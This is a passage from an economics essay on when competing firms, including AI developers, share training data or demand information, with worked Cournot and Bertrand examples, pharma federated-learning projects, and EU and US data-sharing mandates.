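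The effect of sharing data also depends on the kind of learning. Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users, where a firm combines different customers' data, from learning within users, where it learns from repeated use by the same customer. A rival benefits most from data that supports learning across users. If a coding assistant mainly learns each programmer's habits, a programmer's records are of little use to a rival until that programmer switches to it. A leader would then lose little by sharing its records and gain little from the rival's.

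### Fine-tuning on a supplier's model

Competition can also affect how much of its own data a firm uses. Harvey and Thomson Reuters both sell legal assistants that they made by fine-tuning OpenAI's models, which means training them further on legal data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two such firms. The provider of the underlying AI model charges them for fine-tuning and for each use of the finished product. The two firms decide how much data to use, then set their prices.

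If the provider's prices stay the same, stronger price competition leads both firms to use less data, because a better product is worth less to a firm when competition keeps its markup low. Stronger quality competition leads them to use more. In a numerical example based on Qian and colleagues' formulas, doubling the strength of price competition reduces the data each firm uses by about a third, while doubling the strength of quality competition increases it by almost two-thirds.

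When price competition grows stronger, the provider makes fine-tuning cheaper to encourage the firms to use more data. If computing and data preparation are both cheap, this doesn't fully offset the firms' weaker incentive, and customers can end up worse off despite lower prices. If either is expensive, customers gain.

### A rival that can get data elsewhere

In the models so far, a firm that refuses to share keeps its data from its rival. But the rival may be able to buy a substitute. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a publisher that competes with an AI company for users. The publisher chooses how much of its data to share, and the AI company can then pay experts to produce similar material.

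In their example, all the users together are worth 1 to either firm, and replacing the publisher's whole dataset would cost the AI company 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, the AI company buys everything from experts, attracts every user and earns 0.68, while the publisher earns nothing.

If the publisher shares 68% of its data, the AI company attracts 68% of the users and the publisher keeps 32%. The AI company buys no expert data, because more of it could win users only from the remaining 32% and would bring in no more than it cost. The publisher would be willing to pay the AI company to take its data. At a price of 0.1 for the whole dataset, the publisher pays 0.068 for the 68% it shares and earns 0.252, while the AI company earns 0.748. Both firms earn more than they would without sharing.

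The publisher's strategy can change if experts charge less. If replacing the whole dataset cost only 0.2, the publisher would share 45%, and the AI company would buy the other 55% from experts. The publisher would earn 0.20, but only because Taitler and colleagues assume that the AI company can't hold more than one full dataset. A large AI company could probably store both the publisher's data and a full replacement for it, and would then attract every user.

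*Why Specialist Firms Willingly Give Their Data to Big-Tech Rivals* describes a related result by Hemant Bhargava and colleagues. A specialist firm may share its data, even for free, with a large company that enters its market, because this makes the two firms depend on each other.

### What drives each result

The models disagree partly because sharing data doesn't always increase the firms' combined profit:

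| What firms compete for or with | Does sharing raise combined profit? | What can prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prices or quantities, with data lowering costs | Yes, if demand is linear and costs are similar | The laggard has too little data |
| Accuracy, at fixed prices | Yes | Customers are very sensitive, if the firms must share everything |
| Market share alone | No | Some firms do better in a smaller group |
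| Output from machines already bought | Only if total revenue rises with output | The price falls too far |
| Users, when the rival can buy similar data | Yes, by saving the cost of experts | Experts cost too much to be a threat |

If sharing raises combined profit, a leader that refuses full sharing may still accept a deal to share less of its data, such as the equal-gain contract. If sharing lowers combined profit, as it does for the firms with three machines each, no way of dividing the profit can leave both better off.

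None of the newer models compares price-setting firms with otherwise identical firms that set quantities, so none contradicts Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that the break-even ratio is higher under Bertrand competition. But they suggest that the finding matters less when prices hardly move. The list prices of closed AI models rarely change, so over a few months their developers may compete mainly on quality. A leader deciding whether to share data for that long would need to know how many customers a better rival model would attract at current prices. The leader would also have to consider what happens once prices change, because the rival would keep what it learned.

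## Why can sharing market information give the opposite answer?

Two taxi companies that pool their trip records can use them to train a better scheduling model, which lowers costs. They can also use them to estimate how many people want rides, which helps each company decide how many kilometres to drive or what fare to charge. The competition models discussed so far cover only the first use. Economists have studied the second since the early 1980s, and in their best-known case Bertrand firms choose to share their information while Cournot firms don't.

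### Signals and training data

In this older theory, firms exchange signals, which are pieces of information, often inaccurate, about a demand or a cost that a firm doesn't know exactly. For example, a forecast of how many tokens customers will buy next month may change the price or quantity a firm chooses, but it doesn't make the firm's product better or cheaper to supply. Training data, such as a collection of solved programming problems, can make the product both better and cheaper to supply.

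Tsoy and Konstantinov make the same distinction. They expect their conclusions to differ from those of the older papers because the firms in their model share data to improve products or lower costs, not to reduce uncertainty.

### When demand is uncertain for both firms

Suppose two firms sell coding assistants with γ = 0.8 and no marginal cost. The most anyone would pay, which has been 1 so far, is now equally likely to be 1.2 (a good month) or 0.8 (a bad month). Firm 1 always knows which kind of month is coming, while firm 2 knows only the odds. Firm 1 must decide in advance whether to tell firm 2 every month or never.

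Under Cournot competition, the results are:

| | Good month, secret | Good month, shared | Bad month, secret | Bad month, shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1's sales | 0.457 | 0.429 | 0.257 | 0.286 |
| Firm 2's sales | 0.357 | 0.429 | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| Firm 1's profit | 0.209 | 0.184 | 0.066 | 0.082 |

Firm 2 sells more when it hears that demand is high, which lowers the price firm 1 can get, and sells less when it hears that demand is low, which raises that price. Firm 1 loses more than it gains because it has more to sell when demand is high. Sharing reduces its average profit from 0.138 to 0.133.

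Under Bertrand competition, firm 2 responds to the news by changing its price:

| | Good month, secret | Good month, shared | Bad month, secret | Bad month, shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1's price | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.147 | 0.133 |
| Firm 2's price | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| Firm 1's profit | 0.097 | 0.111 | 0.060 | 0.049 |

Now good news leads firm 2 to charge more, so firm 1 gains customers when each sale is most profitable. Bad news leads firm 2 to charge less and take customers from firm 1, but those customers would have earned firm 1 less. On average, sharing raises firm 1's profit from 0.078 to 0.080.

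Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, studied two firms that each have private information about an uncertain linear demand. He proved that if their products are substitutes, sharing this information is a dominant strategy under Bertrand competition and concealing it is a dominant strategy under Cournot. If the products are complements, the results are reversed. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, let Cournot firms reveal their signals about demand fully, partly or not at all. In the only equilibrium she found, they reveal nothing, however closely their signals agree.

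Firms therefore share more under Bertrand, the more competitive model, which is the reverse of the result for training data. This happens because prices are strategic complements and quantities are strategic substitutes. When demand is high, Firm 1 wants its rival to charge more or sell less. A well-informed Bertrand rival does charge more, but a well-informed Cournot rival sells more.

In this example, firm 1's choice is the worse one for buyers under both kinds of competition. Under Cournot, sharing would raise consumer surplus by 0.004, but firm 1 doesn't share. Under Bertrand, it shares, and consumer surplus falls by 0.005, about as much as the two firms gain together. Vives found that when products are substitutes, Cournot firms never make the sharing choice that is best for total welfare, while Bertrand firms may if their products are close substitutes.

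### Exchanging forecasts

So far, firm 1 has disclosed its information without getting any in return. Full sharing of training data is an exchange, so a firm that refuses to share doesn't get its rival's data either. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, distinguish the two arrangements and show that an exchange can be profitable even where disclosure alone is not.

Suppose the coding assistants are less alike, with γ = 0.5, and each Cournot firm has its own forecast of demand. Demand and the errors in each forecast both have a standard deviation of 0.2. Average profits, with firm 1's first in each cell, are:

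| | Firm 2 shares | Firm 2 conceals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 shares | 0.1643, 0.1643 | 0.1632, 0.1649 |
| Firm 1 conceals | 0.1649, 0.1632 | 0.1640, 0.1640 |

Each firm earns more by concealing its demand forecast, whatever the other does, so neither shares. Yet both would earn more if both shared, because they could predict demand better with two forecasts than with one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a contract that requires both firms to share would solve it.

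Raith (1996), in *Product Differentiation, Uncertainty and Price Coordination in Oligopoly*, worked out when such a contract is profitable. With two Cournot firms, it is always profitable if γ is below 0.67 and never profitable if γ is above 0.83. In between, it is profitable only if the forecasts are inaccurate enough. With ten Cournot firms, the two limits fall to 0.18 and 0.48. For Bertrand firms selling substitutes, exchanging forecasts about common demand is always profitable. Cournot firms are therefore less willing to share these forecasts, even in return for their rivals' forecasts, but the difference is large only when the products are close substitutes.

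Currarini and Feri also found that a pair of Cournot firms may exchange forecasts when a larger group would not, even if all the firms sell identical products. This can happen when the errors in the firms' forecasts are related, perhaps because all the firms read the same economic outlook. By comparing forecasts, the pair can better predict what the outsiders believe and how much they will sell, while the outsiders learn nothing. The pair gains more when there are more outsiders.

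### When each firm has its own cost

Suppose demand is certain again and γ is 0.8. Firm 2's marginal cost is 0.2, and firm 1's is either 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability. Only firm 1 learns which, and it must again decide in advance whether to tell firm 2.

If a Cournot rival learns that firm 1's cost is low, it expects firm 1 to sell a lot and cuts its sales from 0.286 to 0.262. If it learns that the cost is high, it raises its sales to 0.310. Firm 1 gains more from the cut than it loses from the increase, because it sells more when its cost is low. Sharing its cost raises firm 1's average profit from 0.0841 to 0.0852.

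A Bertrand rival that learns firm 1's cost is low expects firm 1 to charge a low price, so it cuts its own price from 0.333 to 0.310. If it learns the cost is high, it raises its price to 0.357. Firm 1 therefore faces tougher competition when its markup is large and weaker competition when its markup is small. Sharing its cost lowers firm 1's average profit from 0.0563 to 0.0539.

Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that with two firms and unknown private costs, sharing is dominant under Cournot and concealing is dominant under Bertrand. She contrasted this with the earlier results for common demand. In the examples above, the four cases are:

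| What firm 1 knows | Cournot | Bertrand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demand for both products | Conceals: on good news, the rival sells more and lowers firm 1's price (−0.0049) | Shares: on good news, the rival charges more and sends firm 1 customers (+0.0020) |
| Its own cost | Shares: if the cost is low, the rival sells less and leaves room for firm 1 (+0.0010) | Conceals: if the cost is low, the rival charges less and takes customers from firm 1 (−0.0024) |

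Each number is the change in firm 1's average profit from sharing. In each cell, the opposite news has the opposite effect, but firm 1 then has less at stake.

Cournot competition therefore makes firms more willing to share information about their private costs, just as it makes a leader more willing to share training data, and for the same reason.

### Whose profit does the news concern?

Raith showed that whether the information is about demand or cost is usually not what matters, though the table might suggest it is. His model covers any number of firms, whose demands or costs may be identical, related or independent, and it includes almost all the earlier models as special cases.

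Raith separates two things a rival can learn from a firm's signal. The rival can learn about its own profit, as when firm 2 hears that demand for both products is high. Sharing this information makes the firms' choices move together more closely. If their products are substitutes, that helps firms that set prices and hurts firms that set quantities. The rival can also learn about the other firm's profit, as when it hears about that firm's cost. Raith found that revealing this second kind of information is profitable in every case except Bertrand competition with uncertain costs.

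A Cournot firm therefore shares news about demand that affects only its own product, just as it shares news about its own cost. A rival that knows the firm expects many customers will sell less. But the Cournot firm conceals news about a cost that both firms face, such as the price of electricity, because a rival that expects cheap electricity will sell more.

Whether firms share also depends on how well each already knows its own position. Two Cournot firms that each know their own cost exactly share cost information, even if their costs nearly always move together. Neither then learns anything about its own cost from the other. Earlier writers had attributed this willingness to share to the information being about costs, or to each firm having a different cost.

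A Bertrand firm is also willing to share news about its own demand if it has gained new customers without taking them from its rival. It will charge more, and a rival that knows this will charge more too. But if customers value the firm's product more because it has improved, this has the same effect as a lower cost, and the firm does better to conceal the improvement. An AI firm that sets prices would then have a reason to share figures on market-wide growth but keep quiet about an unexpectedly good new model.

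Bertrand competition with uncertain costs is the exception because a firm's cost affects how much it earns from each customer who switches from its rival. If the rival knows that the firm's cost is high, the rival raises its own price and more customers switch to the firm, but the firm makes little profit on each of them. Raith concluded that the answer in this case depends on the details, and that revealing costs could become a dominant strategy when many firms sell substitutes.

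Hornig and Stadler corrected that conclusion in *No Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, proving that for substitutes with independent costs, concealing is a dominant strategy for any number of firms. They credit Jin with finding the same result independently in 2000. Under their formula, revealing could raise a firm's profit only if its sales rose when every firm raised its price by the same amount, which their demand system rules out. *On the robustness of concealing cost information in oligopoly* extends the result to complements.

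### Deciding before or after the news

In these models, each firm decides whether to share before it sees its signal, and keeps to that decision. It might commit to sharing by joining an industry body that collects figures every month, or by connecting its records to a shared database. Rivals learn nothing from the decision itself, because the firm makes it before knowing whether its signal is good or bad.

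Without such a commitment, firm 1 in the Cournot demand example would want to tell its rival when a month is bad, because doing so raises its profit that month from 0.066 to 0.082. In good months, it would prefer to stay silent. But if the rival knows that firm 1 always has the information and can prove it, the rival will infer from silence that the month is good. The rival then sells 0.429 units, as if firm 1 had told it. Firm 1 earns an average profit of 0.133, compared with 0.138 if it could commit to never sharing the information.

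The Bertrand firm would instead disclose its information in good months, and its rival would take silence to mean a bad month. With voluntary disclosure, the difference between Cournot and Bertrand disappears, because the rival learns everything in both cases. The same thing happens with private costs. Currarini and Feri describe how firms with low costs reveal them and rivals draw conclusions about the firms that stay silent. This is the Cournot pattern, since a Bertrand firm would rather its rival thought its costs were high.

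The argument fails if firm 1 might have no information to share. Suppose it learns only half the time whether the coming month will be good or bad, and can't prove that it hasn't learned. Under Cournot, it reveals bad news and hides good news. Its silence could mean either a good month or no information, so the rival puts the chance of a good month at two in three and sells 0.381 units. The rival would sell 0.429 units if it knew the month would be good, so firm 1 gains by hiding the good news.

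*Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, by Jansen and Pollak, derives this kind of selective disclosure and then tests it in a laboratory. Participants often disclosed selectively, and appeared to do so whether they competed in quantities or prices.

All of this requires information that a rival can check. If the rival couldn't check firm 1's claims about demand, firm 1 would always report a bad month under Cournot and a good month under Bertrand, so the rival would have no reason to believe it. The models with commitment avoid this problem by assuming that firms tell the truth. Trip records or usage logs are harder to fake than a forecast, although a firm can still leave some out.

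### Records that do both jobs

We can now combine the two uses of the taxi companies' records. As before, the leader has 100 units of data and the laggard has 70, with γ = 0.8, a = 0.4, b = 10 and β = 1. Suppose also that the most anyone would pay for a kilometre is 1.2 in good months and 0.8 in bad ones. The leader can tell from its records which kind of month is coming, but the laggard can't unless the leader shares. Full sharing then changes the leader's average profit in two ways:

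| | Cournot | Bertrand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both companies train better models | +0.0017 | −0.0017 |
| The laggard learns about demand | −0.0049 | +0.0020 |
| Total | −0.0032 | +0.0003 |

The leader's decision reverses under both types of competition. A Cournot leader that would share the records for training now refuses, because its rival would learn from them when to put more taxis on the road. A Bertrand leader that would refuse to share them for training now gains slightly from sharing, because its rival learns when to charge higher fares.

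The second effect is proportional to the square of the swing in demand, so halving the swing from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the effect to a quarter. The Cournot leader switches from sharing to refusing when the swing exceeds about 0.12, and the Bertrand leader switches from refusing to sharing when it exceeds about 0.19. Between those two values, the leader refuses under both types of competition. If demand hardly varies, or if both companies can already predict it, Tsoy and Konstantinov's original answer holds.

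A leader may be able to share data for training without sharing information about demand, or the reverse. Last year's trips can still train a scheduling model, but they may reveal little about next month's demand. If the Cournot leader shares only old records that are as good for training as recent ones, it gains the full 0.0017 without revealing its forecast. The Bertrand leader would rather share a monthly demand forecast and keep its detailed records, which gains it 0.0020 instead of 0.0003, though competition authorities may object to such an exchange.

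The OECD's *Information sharing in competition policy* (2026) warns that even aggregated figures can let firms work out what their rivals are doing. With the details removed, the number of records might still show a taxi company how busy its competitor has been.

A rival could use an AI firm's usage logs to improve its coding assistant and to learn which kinds of work customers are starting to pay for. Since the list prices of closed models rarely change, the rival may respond by ordering more computing capacity instead of raising its price. If capacity limits how much the firms can sell, this is the Cournot response, so even a firm that competes on price from day to day would have a reason to keep its demand figures private.

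## Who gains from sharing, and can payments or law bring it about?

When the taxi companies with 100 and 70 units of data set prices at γ = 0.8, the leader refuses to share because it would lose 0.0017, although the laggard would gain 0.0105. Any payment from the laggard between those two amounts would leave both companies better off, and a payment of 0.0061 would split the net gain equally. Sharing would also raise consumer surplus from 0.089 to 0.113, because both companies would charge passengers less.

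### When a payment is enough

A side payment can help only if sharing raises the firms' combined profit. The model gives these changes from full sharing, before any payment:

| | Bertrand, γ = 0.8 | Bertrand, γ = 0.95 | Cournot, γ = 0.8 | Cournot, γ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's profit | −0.0017 | −0.0072 | +0.0017 | +0.0003 |
| Laggard's profit | +0.0105 | +0.0060 | +0.0139 | +0.0135 |
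| Combined profit | +0.0088 | −0.0011 | +0.0156 | +0.0138 |
| Consumer surplus | +0.0243 | +0.0286 | +0.0146 | +0.0143 |
| Total welfare | +0.0331 | +0.0275 | +0.0302 | +0.0281 |

Under Bertrand competition at γ = 0.95, sharing data lowers combined profit from 0.0148 to 0.0136. The leader would need at least 0.0072 to agree, but the laggard would pay no more than 0.0060, so no payment would satisfy both. When products are this similar, price competition leaves little profit except what a cost advantage brings. The leader earns 95% of the combined profit before sharing, and sharing removes its cost advantage. Under Cournot, both firms keep a good markup even with equal costs, so sharing still raises combined profit.

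With these two datasets, a Bertrand leader shares without payment if γ is below 0.72. Between 0.72 and 0.94, it shares only if the laggard pays it, and above 0.94 no payment from the laggard is large enough. A Cournot leader shares without payment up to a γ of 0.98, and sharing raises the firms' combined profit at any γ below 1.

### Other deals that money makes possible

Firms that can pay each other may prefer a different deal. The laggard could sell its data to the leader and receive none in return. Under Bertrand competition, the results would be:

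| | Combined profit, γ = 0.8 | Consumer surplus, γ = 0.8 | Combined profit, γ = 0.95 | Consumer surplus, γ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing | 0.0364 | 0.089 | 0.0148 | 0.108 |
| Full sharing | 0.0452 | 0.113 | 0.0136 | 0.136 |
| Laggard sells its data to the leader | 0.0425 | 0.097 | 0.0289 | 0.116 |

At γ = 0.8, the pair still earns most from full sharing. Above about 0.85, it earns more if the laggard sells its data to the leader, which widens the leader's cost advantage instead of removing it. At 0.95, the leader can then charge so little that the laggard loses all its customers and earns only what the leader paid for the data.

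Passengers gain slightly from this sale, but only because the laggard could return if the leader charged more than 0.519. If the laggard closed permanently, the leader could charge the monopoly price of 0.729, and consumer surplus would fall to 0.037, about a third of its level before the sale.

The form of the payment matters too. Suppose that at γ = 0.95 the companies share everything, and the laggard pays a royalty of 0.084 per kilometre, equal to what it saves by using the leader's data. The leader then earns something on every kilometre the laggard sells, so it has less reason to undercut the laggard. Combined profit more than triples, to 0.0465, and each company earns more than it did without sharing. But even though both companies' models have improved, fares rise from 0.537 and 0.551 to 0.562 and 0.563, and consumer surplus falls from 0.108 to 0.098.

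### Licensing an invention to a rival

Economists studied the same problem earlier in the licensing of inventions. In *On the Licensing of Innovations*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) modelled two firms, one of which develops an innovation and may license it to the other for a fixed fee before both sell their products. In their model, firms don't license major innovations, but equally efficient firms tend to license minor ones.

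In the token example, suppose firm 1 has a method that lets it process a million tokens for $1. If firm 2 spends $2 without the method, a licence raises combined Cournot profit from $16.6 million to $18 million, so both firms can gain if they agree on a suitable fee. If firm 2 spends $5, firm 1 is already close to a monopoly, and a licence would lower combined profit from $18.9 million to $18 million. A licence raises combined profit only if firm 2 spends less than $4.60 without the method. Under Bertrand competition with identical products, the firms would never agree on a fixed fee, however small the innovation, because neither would make a profit once their costs were equal.

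A firm that licenses its method gets only money, while a leader that shares its data also gets the laggard's data, which lowers its own cost and makes a deal easier to reach. In the taxi example, the leader's Bertrand profit at γ = 0.8 falls by 0.0017 when both firms share their data, but would fall by 0.0093 if the leader gave its data and received none.

Katz and Shapiro also found that the possibility of licensing can reduce the reward for innovating if the firm that buys the licence keeps most of the gain. Similarly, a leading AI firm could have less reason to collect data if it expects a laggard to bargain for most of the gain from sharing it.

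### Does sharing raise total welfare?

In the taxi example, full sharing raises total welfare by 26% under Bertrand and 27% under Cournot at γ = 0.8. In an appendix, Tsoy and Konstantinov prove more generally that full sharing between two Cournot firms raises expected welfare if their costs before sharing differ by no more than γ/6. The taxi companies' costs differ by 0.043, well below the limit of 0.133. The proof lowers the higher cost to match the lower one, then lowers both together, and shows that welfare rises at each step.

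The limit is stricter than necessary. The equilibrium formulas imply that, under both Cournot and Bertrand competition, full sharing raises consumer surplus and total welfare whenever both firms had customers before they shared.

Helping a weak firm slightly can still reduce total welfare. Suppose the leader's cost is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.75, again with γ = 0.8 and Cournot competition. If the laggard's cost falls a little while the leader's stays the same, total welfare falls because some sales move from the lower-cost firm to the higher-cost one. Katz and Shapiro likewise found innovations for which a licence is undesirable for both the firms and society. A leader that gives a struggling rival a small share of its data may therefore reduce total welfare, though buyers still pay lower prices.

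Sharing is harder to arrange under Bertrand competition between very similar products. At γ = 0.95, full sharing would gain buyers 0.0286 and lose the firms a combined 0.0011. The buyers' gain is more than enough to compensate the firms, but thousands of buyers can't negotiate a contract. This is the best argument in the model for a subsidy or a legal duty to share.

### Competitors that have trained together

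Drug companies have gone furthest in training models with their rivals. In the MELLODDY project, which received EU funding, ten of them jointly built models that predict how a molecule will behave in laboratory tests. The data included more than 2.6 billion measurements on more than 21 million molecules, from more than 40,000 tests (Heyndrickx et al., *MELLODDY*, 2022).

No company handed over its measurements. *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a chemist who took part in early discussions of the project, describes the method. Each company's model had a common part, which learned to represent molecules, and a private part, which stayed with the company and predicted the results of its own tests. After each small batch of training, the platform combined the ten companies' updates to the common part without revealing any single company's contribution.

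All ten companies ended up with better models, but the gains were modest. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that models came 4% closer to a perfect score on yes-or-no predictions and 2% closer on numerical ones. The companies also measured how often a model could give a definite prediction at a chosen level of confidence. An interim analysis, *Conformal efficiency as a metric for comparative model assessment befitting federated learning* (2022), found a median gain of 5.5% on this measure, while the later review reports 12%. According to the blog post, most of the added predictions were that a molecule would do nothing, which is useful but less exciting than finding one that works.

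More data kept improving the models, with diminishing returns, as the formula a + b/n^β assumes. But the gains were much larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. In Apheris' *Where ADMET models break and why federation is the right fix*, AstraZeneca's former lead on the project explains that many companies run similar tests of these kinds, so each could learn from the others' results. The number of molecules mattered less. (Apheris sells the software for this kind of training, so it has an interest in the answer.) A dataset's size is therefore a poor guide to what a rival would learn from it, and a break-even ratio calculated from size alone could be far off.

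A more recent project produced larger gains. Five companies (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) fine-tuned OpenFold3, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules attached to them. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that the project was announced on October 1, 2025. Each company trained the model on its own computers and shared only the resulting parameters.

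Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the companies trained a joint model on 20,167 private structures and tested it on 1,056 others. The share of molecules the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality predictions of how the molecule and protein meet rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. These figures compare the model before and after training, so they include whatever a company could have gained from its own data. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the joint model also did better than every model trained on one company's data alone, which is the comparison that matters for a decision to share. The joint model led the best public model by about 10 or 11 percentage points.

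Only the companies that take part in a project receive and own its model, so outsiders get nothing, as in the coalition games. The members also change. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined AstraZeneca in a second project, on how tightly molecules bind to proteins. The network now has nine members.

Eli Lilly lets other companies use its models through a platform called TuneLab, and in return they let Lilly train those models on their data, as *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes. Lilly is making a side payment in the form of model access instead of money. In an earlier project, eTRANSAFE, drug companies shared information from over 10,000 drug-safety studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*.

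These projects show that competitors will sometimes train models together without a law requiring it. They are weak evidence on whether the type of competition matters, because they measure how well the models predict, while the theory is about profits, and because they include only companies that agreed to join. A proper test would compare these companies with ones that declined an invitation, and check whether those that declined had more data or sold products more similar to their rivals'.

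Drug discovery also favours sharing more than the taxi market does. A better scheduling model lowers the cost of every kilometre, so a rival that gets one cuts its fares. A better model of molecules lowers the cost of finding a drug, which a company pays once, but not the cost of making each pill. The rival may bring more drugs to market in ten years, but it has no new reason to cut its prices now. Two companies that work on different diseases may not compete at all, in which case γ is close to 0.

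### When the law requires sharing

Search engines are much less promising for voluntary agreements. Google has about 89% of European search traffic, according to *Europe requires Google to share data* (Davison, 2026). If data is proportional to traffic and β is 1, full sharing would lower the combined rivals' extra cost about 65 times as much as Google's. At γ = 0.8, a Bertrand leader accepts a ratio of up to 1.7 and a Cournot leader up to 2.5. Search is free to users, so neither model fits exactly, but it isn't surprising that sharing on this scale has needed a court in the United States and a regulator in Europe.

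In the US, the duty to share data is a remedy for breaking the law. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search index data and some data on how users interact with results. The order excludes advertising data. AI companies building search products may qualify. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing during the appeal.

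In the EU, Google must share search data even if nobody has proved that it broke the law. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest online platforms, requires their search engines to give rival search engines anonymised ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms. The European Commission specified what Google must do in a binding decision on July 16, 2026, which Davison reports will take effect in January 2027. Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026) reports that the Commission also addressed AI companies' access to Google's phone software that day.

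The decision also lets AI chatbots with a search function receive the data alongside ordinary search engines (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). For five years, they will get new records every day at prices based on cost, with the user's location given down to a region about the size of a county (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The decision gives AI companies a right to Google's data but does not require them to share their own users' conversations.

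Both duties run in one direction. In the taxi example under Bertrand at γ = 0.8, a duty on the leader alone would have these effects:

| | No sharing | Leader must give its data | Full sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's profit | 0.0243 | 0.0150 | 0.0226 |
| Laggard's profit | 0.0121 | 0.0278 | 0.0226 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.089 | 0.105 | 0.113 |

Compared with full sharing, the one-way duty gives passengers about two-thirds of the benefit and costs the leader more than five times as much. The laggard overtakes the leader because it trains on 170 units of data while the leader still has 100. A two-way exchange would be better for everyone except the laggard. In search, the two policies would differ little because Google's rivals have little data to give back.

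### When the law forbids it

Companies that share data voluntarily risk breaking competition law. The EU and the US both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, and an exchange of information can be such an agreement even if the companies never discuss prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are strictest about information on what firms plan to charge or produce. The EU makes an exception if, among other conditions, the agreement brings real improvements and consumers get a fair share of the benefits.

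A competition authority might allow the taxi companies to exchange trip records without a royalty, because fares fall. An exchange with a royalty of 0.084 per kilometre would have difficulty getting approval, because passengers pay more even though the companies' costs fall. The authority would view a data sale that ends with the laggard leaving the market much as it would view the purchase of a competitor.

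US companies have been less certain which data exchanges are legal since 2023, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew a set of safe harbours. These had protected exchanges managed by an outside party if the data were more than three months old and came from at least five firms, none of which dominated the figures.

The settlement that the Justice Department proposed with RealPage in November 2025 is closer to the case of AI. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. Under the settlement, the software would stop using competing landlords' private data to calculate a rent, but RealPage could still train its models on such data once it was at least twelve months old. The taxi companies could likewise divide their trip records by age.

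### The case against mandates

Critics of mandates argue that firms will collect less data if they have to give it away. The model bears this out. This table gives the profit a taxi company would gain from one more unit of its own data, in ten-thousandths, under Bertrand at γ = 0.8:

| | Leader | Laggard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No sharing | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Leader must give its data | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Full sharing | 0.3 | 0.3 |

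Under full sharing, the leader's reward for collecting another unit of data falls by 86%. Most of this fall is harmless, because another unit adds less to a pool of 170 than to a pool of 100 and so is also worth less to society. But the leader's share of the resulting gain in total welfare also falls, from 65% without sharing to 14% with full sharing, because more of the gain goes to its rival and to passengers. The one-way duty reduces the leader's reward less than full sharing does, but it reduces the laggard's more, because the laggard can rely on the leader's data.

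There are two good replies to this objection. First, if the laggard in the example kept its 70 units, the leader would have to let its dataset shrink by more than 40%, to about 58 units, before the one-way duty left passengers worse off than no sharing. Second, much of the data is a by-product. A search engine records clicks whenever people use it, and it would hardly turn users away to keep those clicks from a rival. The objection is stronger for data that costs money to make, such as programming problems that experts write and solve for an AI company. If the company had to share these for only the cost of copying them, it would have little reason to commission them.

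Incentives to innovate also depend on how the market develops. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, data-driven markets drift towards monopoly. Once one firm dominates, neither it nor its competitors have much reason to innovate, but sharing user data can prevent this. If they are right, the leader's incentives before a sharing mandate are a poor baseline for judging the mandate, because they might not have lasted anyway.

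Privacy is harder to deal with, because search queries can identify people even without a name attached. Talus (2026), writing for the European Data Protection Board, the body of Europe's privacy regulators, pointed out that anonymisation under Article 6(11) protects only the person who typed the query. If that person searched for a neighbour by name, the neighbour's data is still in the record, and Google and the company receiving the record must each comply with privacy law. She also warned that the proposed safeguards might not be enough in other cases, and asked the Commission to monitor how they work in practice.

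Stronger anonymisation makes the data less useful. The version Google fought for would have removed more than 90% of unique queries, Rijo reports. If a rule like this left the laggard in the taxi example with 10 of the leader's 100 units of data, its cost would fall by 0.018, about a fifth of the 0.084 it would save with all 100. It would keep a fifth of the benefit with a tenth of the data because the first units help most. In search the loss is probably worse, since the rare queries are the ones a small rival has never seen. MELLODDY-style training, where the records stay with their owner, would protect people better, but it needs the owner's cooperation every time the model trains, and a company that shares unwillingly has little reason to cooperate.

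The last objection is that a mandate could help firms collude. Each firm could use the regularly shared data to see how much business its rival is doing, which makes it easier to notice and punish a price cut. Sharing also brings the firms' costs closer together, and firms with equal costs find it easier to agree on a price.

The risk of price fixing depends on which data is shared. Queries and clicks reveal what people are looking for, but search engines don't charge users for answers, so there is no price to fix there. The US order also leaves out advertising data, which comes closest to revealing prices. A duty on AI companies to share usage logs would be riskier, because those logs show how much each customer buys and what for. A delay before sharing, as in the RealPage settlement, would reduce the risk and do little harm to training, since a model learning to program needs fresh data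 much less than a search engine answering questions about this morning's news. The EU's decision, however, requires daily records.
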